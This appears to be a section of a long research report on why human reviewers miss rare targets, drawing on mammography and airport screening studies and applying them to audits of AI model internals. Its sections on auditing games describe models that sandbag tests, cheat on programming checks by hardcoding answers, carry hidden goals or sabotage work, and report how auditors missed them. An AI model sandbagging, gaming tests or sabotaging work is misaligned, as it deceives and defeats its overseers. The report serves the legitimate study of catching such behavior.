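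To find out, researchers could train one model with the dessert objective, one with the security problem and one with both, then randomly assign comparable audit teams to them with equal hours. The effect would be present if teams that found the dessert objective first went on to find the security problem less often than the corrected formula predicts. But each team would supply only one result, so the estimate would be imprecise. If 14 of 20 such teams found the second problem, the true rate could plausibly be between 48% and 85%, whereas a result of 126 out of 180 dashboards narrows the range to between 63% and 76%. Researchers could more easily use work logs to check whether teams stop opening unrelated features after a first discovery, but the logs wouldn't show whether those features would have led to another.

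## Does accuracy fall as a review session goes on?

After an hour of reading dashboards, an auditor may be worse at detecting dangerous features, a decline with time on the task that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The auditor may also be tired from the whole working day, which a ten-minute break won't fix. But practice makes people faster and sometimes more accurate, especially over the first few dozen items. A plot of misses against the time of day combines all these effects, so a team can't tell from it whether to shorten sessions, move them to the morning or leave them alone.

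### Signals that vanish

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea that accuracy falls during a session to radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and fewer aircraft after about 45. Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and he recommended 30-minute shifts.

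One explanation for the decline is that monitoring uses up a limited supply of attention. Another is that monotonous work bores people and their minds drift. If attention runs out, accuracy should fall faster when there is more to inspect, whereas if boredom is the cause, it should fall faster when little is happening. In laboratory vigilance tasks, accuracy falls faster when events come quickly, which favors the limited-attention explanation.

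Mackworth's signal lasted only a moment, so anyone who looked away missed it, whereas a dashboard stays on the screen. A reviewer whose mind wanders for ten seconds can reread the sentence, unless they have already pressed "pass". This should make the decrement smaller for dashboards. But the decrement tends to be larger when people have to compare what they see with a standard held in memory, which dashboard reviewers do constantly.

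Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, re-analyzed six laboratory studies of medical images. Readers' hit rate fell by 41 percentage points over a session of 100 chest CT scans and by 8 points over 100 chest X-rays. Over 60 bone X-rays, the hit rate hardly changed, but false alarms fell by 27 points. In sessions of only 27 mammograms, the hit rate rose by 15 points and false alarms fell by 8, as expected if readers improve with practice. The CT task, which had the largest drop in hit rate, was also the most like Mackworth's clock, because the scans scrolled past at a fixed speed. But the CT study only partly randomized the order of its cases, so some of the drop may have come from harder scans appearing late in the session.

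### Reading mammograms in opposite orders

In England, two people read each woman's screening mammograms. If both go through a batch in the same order, both will be least alert for the same women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested whether it helps to have one of them read the batch in reverse order. Software at 46 screening centers randomly assigned 37,688 batches, covering about 1.2 million women, to be read in the same order or in opposite orders.

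Reversing the order made no difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the two readers used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. The rates at which they recalled women for more tests (4.14% and 4.17%) and disagreed with each other (3.43% and 3.48%) were also nearly the same. In 30 of the centers, the second reader could see the first one's verdict, which might have hidden a benefit, but the result was the same in the other 16. A typical batch had only 35 cases, and 40 cases take 20 to 30 minutes, so the sessions may have been too short for accuracy to fall much.

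Individual readers in the trial were about as likely to detect a cancer at the 40th case in a batch as at the first, but the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

For the 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues joined consecutive batches into sessions of up to 200 cases and added cancers found within three years of screening. Over 200 cases without a break of at least 20 minutes, the recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. Cancer detection did not fall significantly. The changes appeared in both readers when they went through the same batches in opposite orders, so easier cases at the end of a session can't explain them. They also appeared in sessions of every length, so a tendency for fast readers to work longer can't explain them either.

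The English study found no significant fall, but its results are consistent with a small one. Each additional five cases multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 cases, that compounds to a fall of about 4%, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists found a statistically significant fall of 5% over the first 100 cases, along with 19% fewer false alarms. That study couldn't count cancers that readers had missed, and its radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later. Even so, the English and Norwegian estimates are nearly the same.

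A slightly stricter criterion would produce a fall of about this size. In the first session of a working day, English readers flagged 4.7% of healthy women among the first 30 cases and 3.5% from the 91st case on. If d′ stayed the same, that shift in criterion would lower a hit rate of 80% to about 76%, a relative fall of 5%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favor this kind of explanation, in which readers become stricter and search for less time, much as people do when targets are rare.

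### The 20-minute rule at airports

European law lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for up to 20 minutes at a time, then requires a ten-minute break or a switch to another task. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) found little evidence from baggage screening to support this limit. An airport security expert told Buser's team that it was probably based on vigilance research, meaning experiments like Mackworth's.

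Her thesis includes a laboratory test of the rule. Seventy-one professional screeners inspected bags for an hour, some with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and some without. Their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones did not decline in either group, and it improved slightly after the first 20 minutes. However, screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress.

Every screener took the test twice, once with threats in 12.5% of bags and once with threats in 50%. Over the first 20 minutes, they became less willing to report a threat when threats were rarer and more willing when threats were common, then stayed at that level. Tiredness should have shifted their responses in the same direction both times. Some of the apparent decline early in a session may therefore come from people learning how common targets are.

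Field studies at airports use seeded targets, which are pictures of weapons and bombs that software adds to X-rays of real bags. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-month study at an international airport in which 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The two groups found almost the same share of seeded targets, 85.5% and 85.7%. Within the longer sessions, the share found fell only when screeners were checking many images per minute.

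An earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez found the same pattern in sessions of up to 30 minutes. Hit rates held steady when screeners worked slowly. When they inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, or one every 11 seconds, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the share of targets they missed more than doubled. This is the best evidence for a limit of about 20 minutes, but it applies only to fast work.

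The largest data set shows a decline even within the legal limit on session length. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 642,035 decisions on seeded targets by 1,482 screeners, in sessions of up to 25 minutes. The hit rate fell as sessions went on, and fell faster at a high pace, but the effect was tiny. For a screener with an 85% hit rate, each standard deviation of time on task would lower the rate by about 0.3 percentage points. Working in a quiet room instead of at the noisy checkpoint made about four times as much difference.

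These results are evidence against boredom as the explanation, because boredom should have hurt performance most when bags came slowly. Simple exhaustion doesn't fit well either, because tired people would be expected to slow down, but the screeners in Buser and colleagues' field study sped up and sent fewer bags for a manual search. Buser and colleagues prefer a theory by Rubinstein in which people save effort by working faster and saying "no target" more often. Results from much longer sessions also fit this theory. *Temporal effects in a security inspection task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007) found that over four hours or 1,000 images, certified screeners' hits and false alarms both fell, while their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones stayed the same.

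### The end of the working day

In 2010, Krupinski and colleagues tested how tiredness from a day's work affects accuracy. Radiologists and trainees judged 60 bone X-rays, half of them with fractures, before and after a day of clinical reading. The average area under the ROC curve fell from about 0.89 to 0.85. For a reader with no bias toward either answer (c = 0), that means missing 3 or 4 percentage points more of the fractures. This was a loss of discriminability, unlike most of the changes within a session.

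The English mammography trial found no such loss. Screening found cancer in 0.85% of women whether both readers examined the batch first that day or both examined it later. But readers typically did only one to four batches a day, so "later" often meant the second half-hour of reading, not the end of a long shift.

### Session length, breaks and case order for dashboards

Nobody has measured these effects in people reading dashboards, but evidence from other tasks supports limiting how fast reviewers work more than how long they work. Reviewers who spend about a minute on each dashboard work at roughly the same pace as the English mammogram readers, who showed no clear loss of accuracy after an hour or more. Those who spend only a few seconds on each are closer to the pace of the busy baggage screeners. A sensible rule would limit fast sorting to 20 minutes and slower review to about an hour,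 with reviewers free to stop sooner.

The mammogram readers chose their own breaks, and the screeners in the four-month study could stop when they felt tired. The screeners averaged 35 minutes of the 60 allowed and said that continuing became hard after about 40. Long sessions in these studies therefore come disproportionately from people who still felt fresh, so the results don't justify making anyone read for two hours.

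Advice on breaks from breast screening may not suit an audit. After the 2016 trial, CLAHRC WM, a health research body in the English West Midlands, relayed a suggestion that batches of up to 60 cases were likely to be beneficial. The 2024 analysis recommends allowing uninterrupted sessions of up to 200. The reason for this advice is that readers call back more healthy women for further tests just after a break. An audit team that fears misses more than wasted follow-ups might want more frequent breaks, so that its reviewers flag features more readily. However, the extra recalls in England came with few if any extra cancers, so reviewers' comfort is a better reason for frequent breaks than better detection.

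Each reviewer should see the dashboards in a different random order. Giving a second reviewer the reverse order is harmless, but the trial gives no reason to expect a benefit. If the team may run out of time, it makes sense to start with the features that the pre-filter rates as most suspicious. But targets then become rarer as the session goes on, which could change reviewers' standards in a way that is hard to distinguish from fatigue.

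### Checking an audit team's own logs

Even a small team can start looking for these changes using the time and verdict of every review, which its software probably records already. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) used the records of seven readers at one center. It treated any gap of more than an hour as a break and compared each reader's first ten cases after a break with the next ten. The recall rate was 2.3% higher in the first ten.

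The team could count 20 minutes without a verdict on a dashboard as a break between sessions, then repeat the analysis with 10 and 60 minutes to see whether the cutoff changes the results. It should number the dashboards in each session and track the flag rate and reading time by position, comparing only sessions of similar length. It should also include time since the start of the working day as a separate variable, or fatigue from other work will look like a vigilance decrement.

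The team can't tell from flag rates alone whether reviewers are missing more, so it also needs to seed targets at random positions. Comparing hits with false alarms will then help the team distinguish a stricter criterion from a lower d′. The targets must be hard enough that reviewers miss some. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues found in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that about 100 targets per screener gave a reasonably reliable individual score, provided that the average hit rate was below 90%.

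A team would need about 290 seeded targets in each half of its sessions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80% in the first half to 70% in the second. At the 3% seeding rate of the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, reviewers would have to read more than 19,000 dashboards. Detecting a fall to 76%, about the size of the Norwegian decline, would take nearly 1,700 seeded targets in each half. Most audit teams could therefore rule out a collapse in the hit rate but not a slow decline.

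When reviewers choose when to stop, the team also can't tell from the logs how accurate they would have been if they had continued. To find out, the team could randomly set each session's limit at 30 or 60 minutes and still let reviewers stop early. It could then compare hit rates over all the dashboards assigned to each limit, including any that reviewers left for another day.

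## What have audits of model internals shown so far?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies how common dangerous features are in a review queue and measures how many of them reviewers miss. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) has the closest design. It varied how common targets were and found that human labelers had more misses when targets were rarer, but the labelers weren't judging model features. Audits of real models, such as the screening of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, can't supply a miss rate because nobody knows what there was to find. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which people rated how much sense features made, and from tests in which auditors looked for problems that researchers had planted in whole models.

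### People rating features

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could understand features from a new type of SAE as well as those from the standard type. Five raters judged 150 features from one language model, and seven judged 192 from another, in random order and without knowing which type each came from. They looked mainly at the examples that activated each feature most strongly, wrote an explanation if they had one, and rated whether the feature was interpretable as "yes", "maybe" or "no". On a scale from 0 to 2, the new type scored 0.13 points higher, too small a difference to settle which was better. Later in 2024, much the same team had five people each rate one feature from each of 81 SAEs, this time using examples from the whole activation range, and again found little difference between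 types.

The raters were comparing SAEs and weren't asked to look for dangerous features. They would probably have given the same confident "yes" to a harmless feature, such as one for Ptolemaic epicycles, as to the one for treacherous turns. The raters' misses also can't be counted, because there were no correct answers to check against. In the first study, only one person rated each feature, so the ratings don't show how often two people would disagree.

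Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, did measure agreement. They built an AI agent that explains how the texts that activate a feature relate to the words it promotes. One of their illustrations is a feature that is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". Two researchers independently rated 40 of the agent's explanations for plausibility, and they agreed on whether an explanation was good enough in 37 cases. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so Liu and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa:

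κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers' κ was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed less often (70%, κ = 0.58) on whether a feature's triggers and effects had the same meaning, different but related meanings, or no clear connection. According to an automatic classification, the meanings differed for 71% of features whose triggers and effects both had reliable explanations. A reviewer who reads only the triggers will therefore often have a poor idea of what a feature does.

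An audit team looking for rare features shouldn't expect a κ of 0.83, even from equally skilled reviewers. Liu and colleagues chose explanations with low, middle and high automatic scores, so neither verdict was rare. Two reviewers who each have a d′ of 2 and a c of 0, and who make their errors independently, would agree on 73% of dashboards if half were targets, giving a κ of 0.47. At a prevalence of 1% they would still agree on 73%, but chance would give 72%, so κ would fall to 0.03. A low κ in a real audit may therefore reflect rare targets more than careless reviewers.

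### A search for models that hide their abilities

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors on whole models. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a game in which a red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid their abilities during tests. A blue team, which did not know which two, had 160 person-hours to classify the models and then another 80 in which it could also train them. The table gives the blue team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

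| Model | Truth | After 160 hours | After 80 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team judged only Oak correctly. It wrongly flagged all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Its verdict on Oak was also partly based on a mistake. Oak held back only on a set of hacking challenges, but the team thought it more likely that Oak was holding back on a general reasoning test (92%) than on the hacking challenges (75%). In the second phase, the team correctly flagged Cedar and cleared Maple but wrongly reversed its verdict on Oak, so it finished with two of five correct. Training Oak on the hacking challenges would probably have exposed it, but the team ran out of time to do this.

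The blue team used probes to look for deception inside the models. The probe scores for Cedar were high across many of the tests, but the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. The probes also reacted to harmless habits of speech in other models, and the team couldn't be sure that they had learned to detect deception at all. This is perhaps the clearest published case of people missing a problem in a model's internals despite having the relevant signal.

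The team didn't use SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, once the researchers knew the answers, they applied existing SAEs to Cedar and Oak. The most active features included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal, which is weak evidence of sandbagging. Another feature, for admitting that information may be incorrect, was more active on Cedar's tests than in ordinary chat. But it wasn't among the most active features, so a reviewer who checked only those would have missed it.

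SAEs might also have caused false alarms. Cedar and Oak were modified versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, and the unmodified Llama would have looked suspicious too. The unmodified model's most active feature during the tests was about explaining why it couldn't fulfill an unethical request, although it hadn't explicitly refused anything. Taylor and colleagues remained divided on how much SAEs would have helped. They also warn that one team's results on a handful of models aren't enough to estimate a detection rate.

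### An AI auditor and 56 planted models

Blinded games with people are hard to repeat, because the players learn the answers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead. They planted each of 14 hidden behaviors, from constant flattery to a secret preference for Russia's interests, in four differently trained models, for a total of 56 models. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now far behind the best. It examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

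Using ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58%. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model, though they helped with one behavior, skepticism about regulating AI. In models trained one particular way, the investigator found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs without SAEs and 8 of 16 with them. The improvement came from features for AI governance and criticism of governments, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. With each of three other tools, it found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

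These results don't show that feature dashboards are useless. The SAE tool listed the features that were most active on 50 general questions, after a language model had removed the parts that looked incoherent. If a behavior appears only in particular circumstances, such as when the user works at a certain company, those questions may not have activated any feature related to it. The investigator would have missed the behavior because of how the tool selected features, even if it interpreted the listed features correctly.

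### Unseen, unrecognized or dismissed

Some tools in *AuditBench* found the right evidence but didn't help the investigator succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the investigator underused good tools, was distracted by noisy ones, and failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. Radiologists divide misses into search, recognition and decision errors, and this division helps show where the evidence was lost in each case.

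Kundel and Nodine based that division on the eye movements of radiologists looking for nodules in chest X-rays. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, about 30% of the misses were search errors, in which the radiologist never looked at the nodule. Another 25% were recognition errors, in which the radiologist looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds, and 45% were decision errors, in which the radiologist looked at it for longer.

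An investigator who neglects a useful tool makes something like a search error. One tool in *AuditBench* let the investigator give the audited model plain text to continue. In two-thirds of the runs that offered this tool, the investigator never used it. When the software wrote the opening text instead of the investigator, this approach worked better than any other tool.

Distraction also leads to search errors. Some runs gave the investigator summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool. When it read them, it questioned the model only about a third as often as without Petri, and in half of those runs it used its questions to check ideas from Petri. With the summaries, it found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 without them. This resembles a subsequent search miss, except that the investigator often spent its effort on a false lead.

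A failure to form a hypothesis can be a recognition error or a decision error. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. That looks like a recognition error. Another model grew steadily more excitable over a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator decided that the model was just trying to please the user. That is closer to a decision error, as is the blue team's dismissal of the probes on Cedar.

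The comparison with radiology is loose in one respect, because a radiologist already knows what a nodule looks like, while the investigator had to think of the hidden behavior before any evidence could count for it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that coming up with the right hypothesis was much harder than checking it.

Kundel and Nodine's 600-millisecond cut-off would also be hard to apply to text. Nobody can read a snippet that quickly, so a longer look doesn't prove that a reviewer recognized anything. Adamo and colleagues point out that a single cut-off may misclassify errors even in radiology, because some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others. For text, software could instead record which examples the reviewer opened, and the reviewer's notes would show whether they had noticed the important one.

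Auditors also can't assume that the three errors occur in the same proportions as in radiology, because those proportions vary between imaging tasks. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, decision errors are the most common kind in chest X-rays but made up a fairly small share in one study of chest CT scans. In a virtual flight through the colon, where the display takes the viewer past every part, most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors. An audit team should find out which kind its own reviewers make before choosing a remedy. For example, showing readers where they have looked addresses only the misses in which they never looked at the target, according to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*.

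An auditor can also notice a problem and then leave it out of the report. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. An AI auditing agent tested all five, and its summaries of individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage. But its overall reports mentioned sabotage for only one of the three saboteurs, because a few clear cases got lost among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehavior. A researcher who read some of the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. This audit examined behavior rather than internals, but a system that summarizes thousands of dashboards could omit a dangerous feature in the same way.

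### Tests in which something is usually wrong

All of these tests used models that were far more likely to have a hidden problem than an auditor would normally expect. Two out of five models had one in the sandbagging game, three out of five in Treutlein and colleagues' game, and all 56 in *AuditBench*. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) described an earlier game in which four teams examined a single model with a hidden objective, and three of them found it. The auditors knew they were taking part in a test, so they had good reason to keep looking. Routine audits probably find nothing serious most of the time, and a team that has found nothing can stop without feeling that it has failed.

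The earlier calculation for an ideal reviewer suggests how much this could matter. With a d′ of 2 and equally costly errors, that reviewer missed 90% of targets at a prevalence of 1%. If 40% of the models are bad, the best criterion falls to 0.2 and the miss rate to 21%. Real auditors would presumably treat a miss as worse than a false alarm, which would reduce both miss rates. But a detection rate measured at 40% prevalence would still be a poor estimate of the rate at 1%.

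*AuditBench* can't measure how often an investigator wrongly concludes that a model has no problem. The investigator was told to identify a planted behavior and had to end every run with guesses, so it could name the wrong problem but couldn't answer that there was none. The benchmark also has no clean models, so the false-alarm rate, sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) can't be calculated.

Dangerous features could still be rare inside these models. A model with one planted objective might have a handful of relevant features among tens of thousands, so an auditor reading its dashboards would see mostly harmless ones. But auditors in these tests know that the model probably has a planted problem, so they may read dashboards more patiently than they would in ordinary work. Radiologists likewise spent longer on normal images when they expected more abnormal ones.

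Researchers have a practical reason for making problems common in their tests. The blue team spent an average of 32 hours per model in the first phase. At that pace, a test with two sandbaggers among 200 models would take 6,400 hours, or about three and a half years of one person's work, and give researchers only two chances to observe a miss.

The 40% prevalence of sandbaggers in the sandbagging game was probably not enough on its own to cause the false alarms. The blue team knew that some of the models were probably bad, and it flagged four out of five, which seems to support the argument that such tests make auditors too ready to flag. But the researchers had run a shorter trial game with the same mix of two sandbaggers and three harmless models, and the blue team raised no false alarms there. It caught one sandbagger and was moderately suspicious of the other.

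The comparison is imperfect because the two blue teams had only one member in common and the sandbaggers in the final game were harder to detect. But the main change affecting the harmless models was that two of them now had odd habits, which the red team had added to confuse the auditors. Taylor and colleagues attribute the false alarms largely to these habits. Yew had no such habits and was essentially a copy of a model that the blue team already knew to be harmless. The team found Yew suspicious because they had expected a more capable model. This suspicion did come from an expectation, but one about ability rather than about how many models were bad.

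The game's rules also affected the blue team's answers. To win, the team had to give every sandbagger a sandbagging probability of at least 90% and every harmless model at most 50%. An answer between those values could never win, so a team that thought a model was 60% likely to be sandbagging had a reason to say 90%. This would exaggerate the team's confidence, and Taylor and colleagues think it did, but it doesn't explain why the team judged all three harmless models more likely than not to be sandbagging.

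Readiness to flag can't explain the whole result either, because it should also have helped the team catch Cedar. The simplest explanation is that the team could barely tell the two kinds of model apart. It cleared a sandbagger, which would have had a 40% chance of happening if it had picked four models to flag at random.

In Treutlein and colleagues' game, bad models were even more common, but the auditor gave both harmless models less than a 50% chance of being saboteurs, despite some warning signs. The evidence against the real saboteurs was also much clearer in this game. High prevalence may make auditors more willing to flag models, but the number of false alarms also depends on how well they can tell good models from bad. With a criterion of −0.5, which favors flagging, an auditor with a d′ of 1 flags half of the harmless models, while one with a d′ of 4 flags only 7%.

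The false alarms are therefore weak evidence about prevalence in either direction. The reasons to distrust these detection rates are the results of experiments with other tasks and the fact that no test made auditors work through a long run of clean models.

If people do miss more when they expect to find little, success rates from these games are probably too optimistic for routine audits of equally difficult models. A team that expected nothing to be wrong would be unlikely to do better on Cedar than one that spent 160 hours looking for sandbaggers. But real problems may be harder or easier to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model narrowly on one behavior can leave traces that are easy to read. That would make planted problems easier to find than natural ones. The sandbaggers could be harder to find than natural cases, because a red team built them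 to fool auditors. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also questions whether tools that help auditors find planted behaviors help with those that arise naturally.

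## Which measures help a single reviewer find rare targets?

Most routine audits will include few dangerous features, so a team needs ways to keep its reviewers from missing them. Psychologists have tried at least a dozen measures on people who search for rare targets. Many had no effect on the extra misses that rarity causes. Several others worked mainly by making people more willing to flag items, which also produces more false alarms.

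The cost of a measure depends on whether it lowers the criterion or improves discriminability. Take the cautious reviewer from the first section, who found five of the ten targets among 1,000 dashboards. Either kind of improvement could raise the number of hits to eight:

| | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious reviewer (d′ = 2, c = 1) | 5 | 23 |
| Lower criterion (d′ = 2, c = 0) | 8 | 157 |
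| Better discriminability (d′ = 3, c = 0.5) | 8 | 23 |

Lowering the criterion produces about 45 extra false alarms for each extra target found. That is worthwhile if an automated test can check a flag in a minute, but not if a researcher needs a day to check each one.

### Adding targets to the queue

Airports seed X-rays of real bags with fictional threats using a system called threat image projection, which notifies screeners afterwards that the threat wasn't real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the system is used both to make threats more common and to measure screeners' performance. At many airports, screeners who find too few of the fictional threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

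It is less clear how much the system helps screeners find real threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. But performance data from the system are classified, and an airport that buys new software may also change other things that affect detection. Laboratory experiments give a better idea of the effect of adding targets.

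*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2007 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues added bursts of frequent targets to a search task. Volunteers searched 1,000 simulated bags without feedback, and 2% of the bags contained a threat. Ten bursts of 40 bags interrupted this run. Half of the bags in each burst contained a threat, and volunteers learned after each bag whether they had been right. They were then no more likely to miss a threat in the 1,000 bags than in the bursts. They also made more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly lowered the criterion.

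Two later studies found that bursts raised d′ as well. One tested cytologists, who look for cancerous cells under a microscope, and the other tested newly trained airport screeners. The screeners searched five sets of bags, and only the fourth had many threats. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, they did better on that set and on the fifth, when threats were rare again. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because the fifth set always came last.

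On dashboards, Wolfe's schedule would mean 40 practice pages for every 100 real ones. Even that may be too few, since a burst's effect fades within a few dozen trials, according to Chen and Howe.

Chen and Howe therefore tried to keep targets common all the time. In Australia, two people read each mammogram, and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe instead had only one person read each image first and used the time saved for catch trials, extra images that always contain a target. This raised prevalence from 4% to 44% without adding work. The volunteers knew why the extra images were there, because nobody could hide such a scheme from real radiologists.

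In the more realistic of Chen and Howe's two experiments, the targets were blurred disks that resembled tumors. Catch trials raised the hit rate, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ hardly changed. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. An audit team could decide differently, because a false alarm about a feature doesn't frighten a patient, but a 20% false alarm rate would still mean 2,000 follow-ups for 10,000 harmless dashboards. The experiment also compared one first reader who had catch trials with two who had none, so it doesn't isolate the effect of catch trials on a single reviewer. Only 14 people did the first readings.

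### Probe trials

Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets through the task instead. They had 102 students search 250 displays of Ls for a T, which appeared in 10% of the displays. Some of the students also did a version with 50 extra displays, called probes, at random points. Every probe contained a T, and a red circle marked it after the student answered. The others got their 50 extra displays in a single burst, and half of those displays contained a T. Both methods raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays by a similar amount, and false alarms remained at about 2% or less.

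The second experiment matters most for audits. People looked for two letters at once, a T and an O, each appearing in 10% of the ordinary displays. When every probe contained the same letter, people found more of that letter but no more of the other. When the probes were mixed, the benefit for each letter grew with the share of probes that contained it.

The 150 ordinary displays included 15 with each letter, so each of the two targets, T and O, appeared in 10% of them. Adding 50 probes with a T raised the T's share to 32.5% (65 of 200 displays) and lowered the O's to 7.5%.

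In an eye-tracking experiment, 32 people found 76% of the targets with probes, up from 68% without them. With probes, they looked first at items that resembled the letter in most of the probes, but they didn't inspect more items before giving up. Misses in which they never looked at the target fell from 17.8% to 12.5% of the displays with a target, while misses in which they looked at it and dismissed it did not change reliably.

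In the last experiment, half of the volunteers got no feedback on the probes. The probes still helped them, which suggests that probes work mainly by making a target seem more common. Becker and colleagues recommend feedback anyway, partly because people who get none miss about 30% of the probes, and a probe they miss can't change what they expect.

It is uncertain whether probes improve discriminability. Becker and colleagues think they may, because hits rose and false alarms did not, but false alarms were too rare for them to calculate d′. A lower criterion would produce almost the same results. If false alarms start at 1%, lowering the criterion enough to raise hits from 68% to 76% would raise false alarms only to about 1.8%, or one more per person in 120 displays. The eye movements are better evidence of a real gain in search, though only for targets that resemble the probes.

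In a doctoral thesis, *The Role of Selection History in Low-Prevalence Visual Search*, Smith (2021) found that people missed fewer rare targets when they held the target in working memory as they searched. Rewarding them beforehand for a particular feature or having them practice a simple action made no difference. An audit team could easily try this by showing reviewers an example of a dangerous feature before each batch, but the example would probably prime them only for similar features.

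### Changing how people search

Making people search more thoroughly has mostly not helped them find rare targets, though it should if people miss them because they stop too early. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts. The effect of rarity remained when researchers split each display in two and showed the halves one after the other, so that people had fewer items to search at a time. It also remained when people had to wait before answering, and when an eye tracker showed them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Filming people while they searched improved detection in general but did not reduce the effect.

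On a dashboard, a split search would show the strongest examples on one screen and the weaker ones on the next. This could still help a reviewer notice a second meaning that appears only in the weaker examples, but these results give no reason to expect it to reduce the misses caused by rarity.

In similarity search, people pick the item most like the target in every display, whether or not the display contains a target. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* describes three experiments on this method, with 125 adults in total. With ordinary instructions, the same displays produced a strong low-prevalence effect. With similarity search, the researchers detected no such effect, and people often picked the target when it was present.

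Similarity search works without training, but it produces the equivalent of a false alarm on every display that has no target. Gillies and Kosovicheva tried to fix this by adding a second step in which people said whether the item they had picked was a target. According to Becker and colleagues, the low-prevalence effect returned in that step. The method is therefore useful only if something other than the searcher's yes-or-no verdict can separate real targets from the other picks.

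### Marks from software

Software already helps dashboard reviewers by labeling each page, and a team could easily add a danger rating. The nearest equivalent in medicine is computer-aided detection, which draws a box around anything the software flags as suspicious. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that such software has done little to improve cancer detection in clinics, and tests whether showing the boxes later helps.

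Students judged 1,000 mammograms in each version of the task, and 100 of these contained a cancer. A box correctly marked 60 of the cancers, 20 had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. Boxes also appeared on a quarter of the healthy mammograms.

When the boxes appeared together with the image, the students in one experiment missed only 6% of the correctly marked cancers. But they missed 29% of all the cancers, so they must have missed at least 40% of those that weren't correctly marked, and they did worst on cancers with no box at all. Kunar attributes this to over-reliance on the software. Some reliance was sensible, though, because only 20 of the 695 mammograms without a box (2.9%) contained a cancer, compared with 26% of those with one. When software marks most of the targets, targets become even rarer among the unmarked images, which gives people a reason to require stronger evidence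 before reporting one there.

Showing the boxes only after a first verdict reduced misses to 21%, with no clear change in false alarms. However, the improvement came mainly from cancers with a box in the wrong place. Misses of unmarked cancers did not fall significantly, and misses of correctly marked ones rose from 6% to 11%, perhaps because the students were reluctant to change their minds. They spent only about half a second on the second look.

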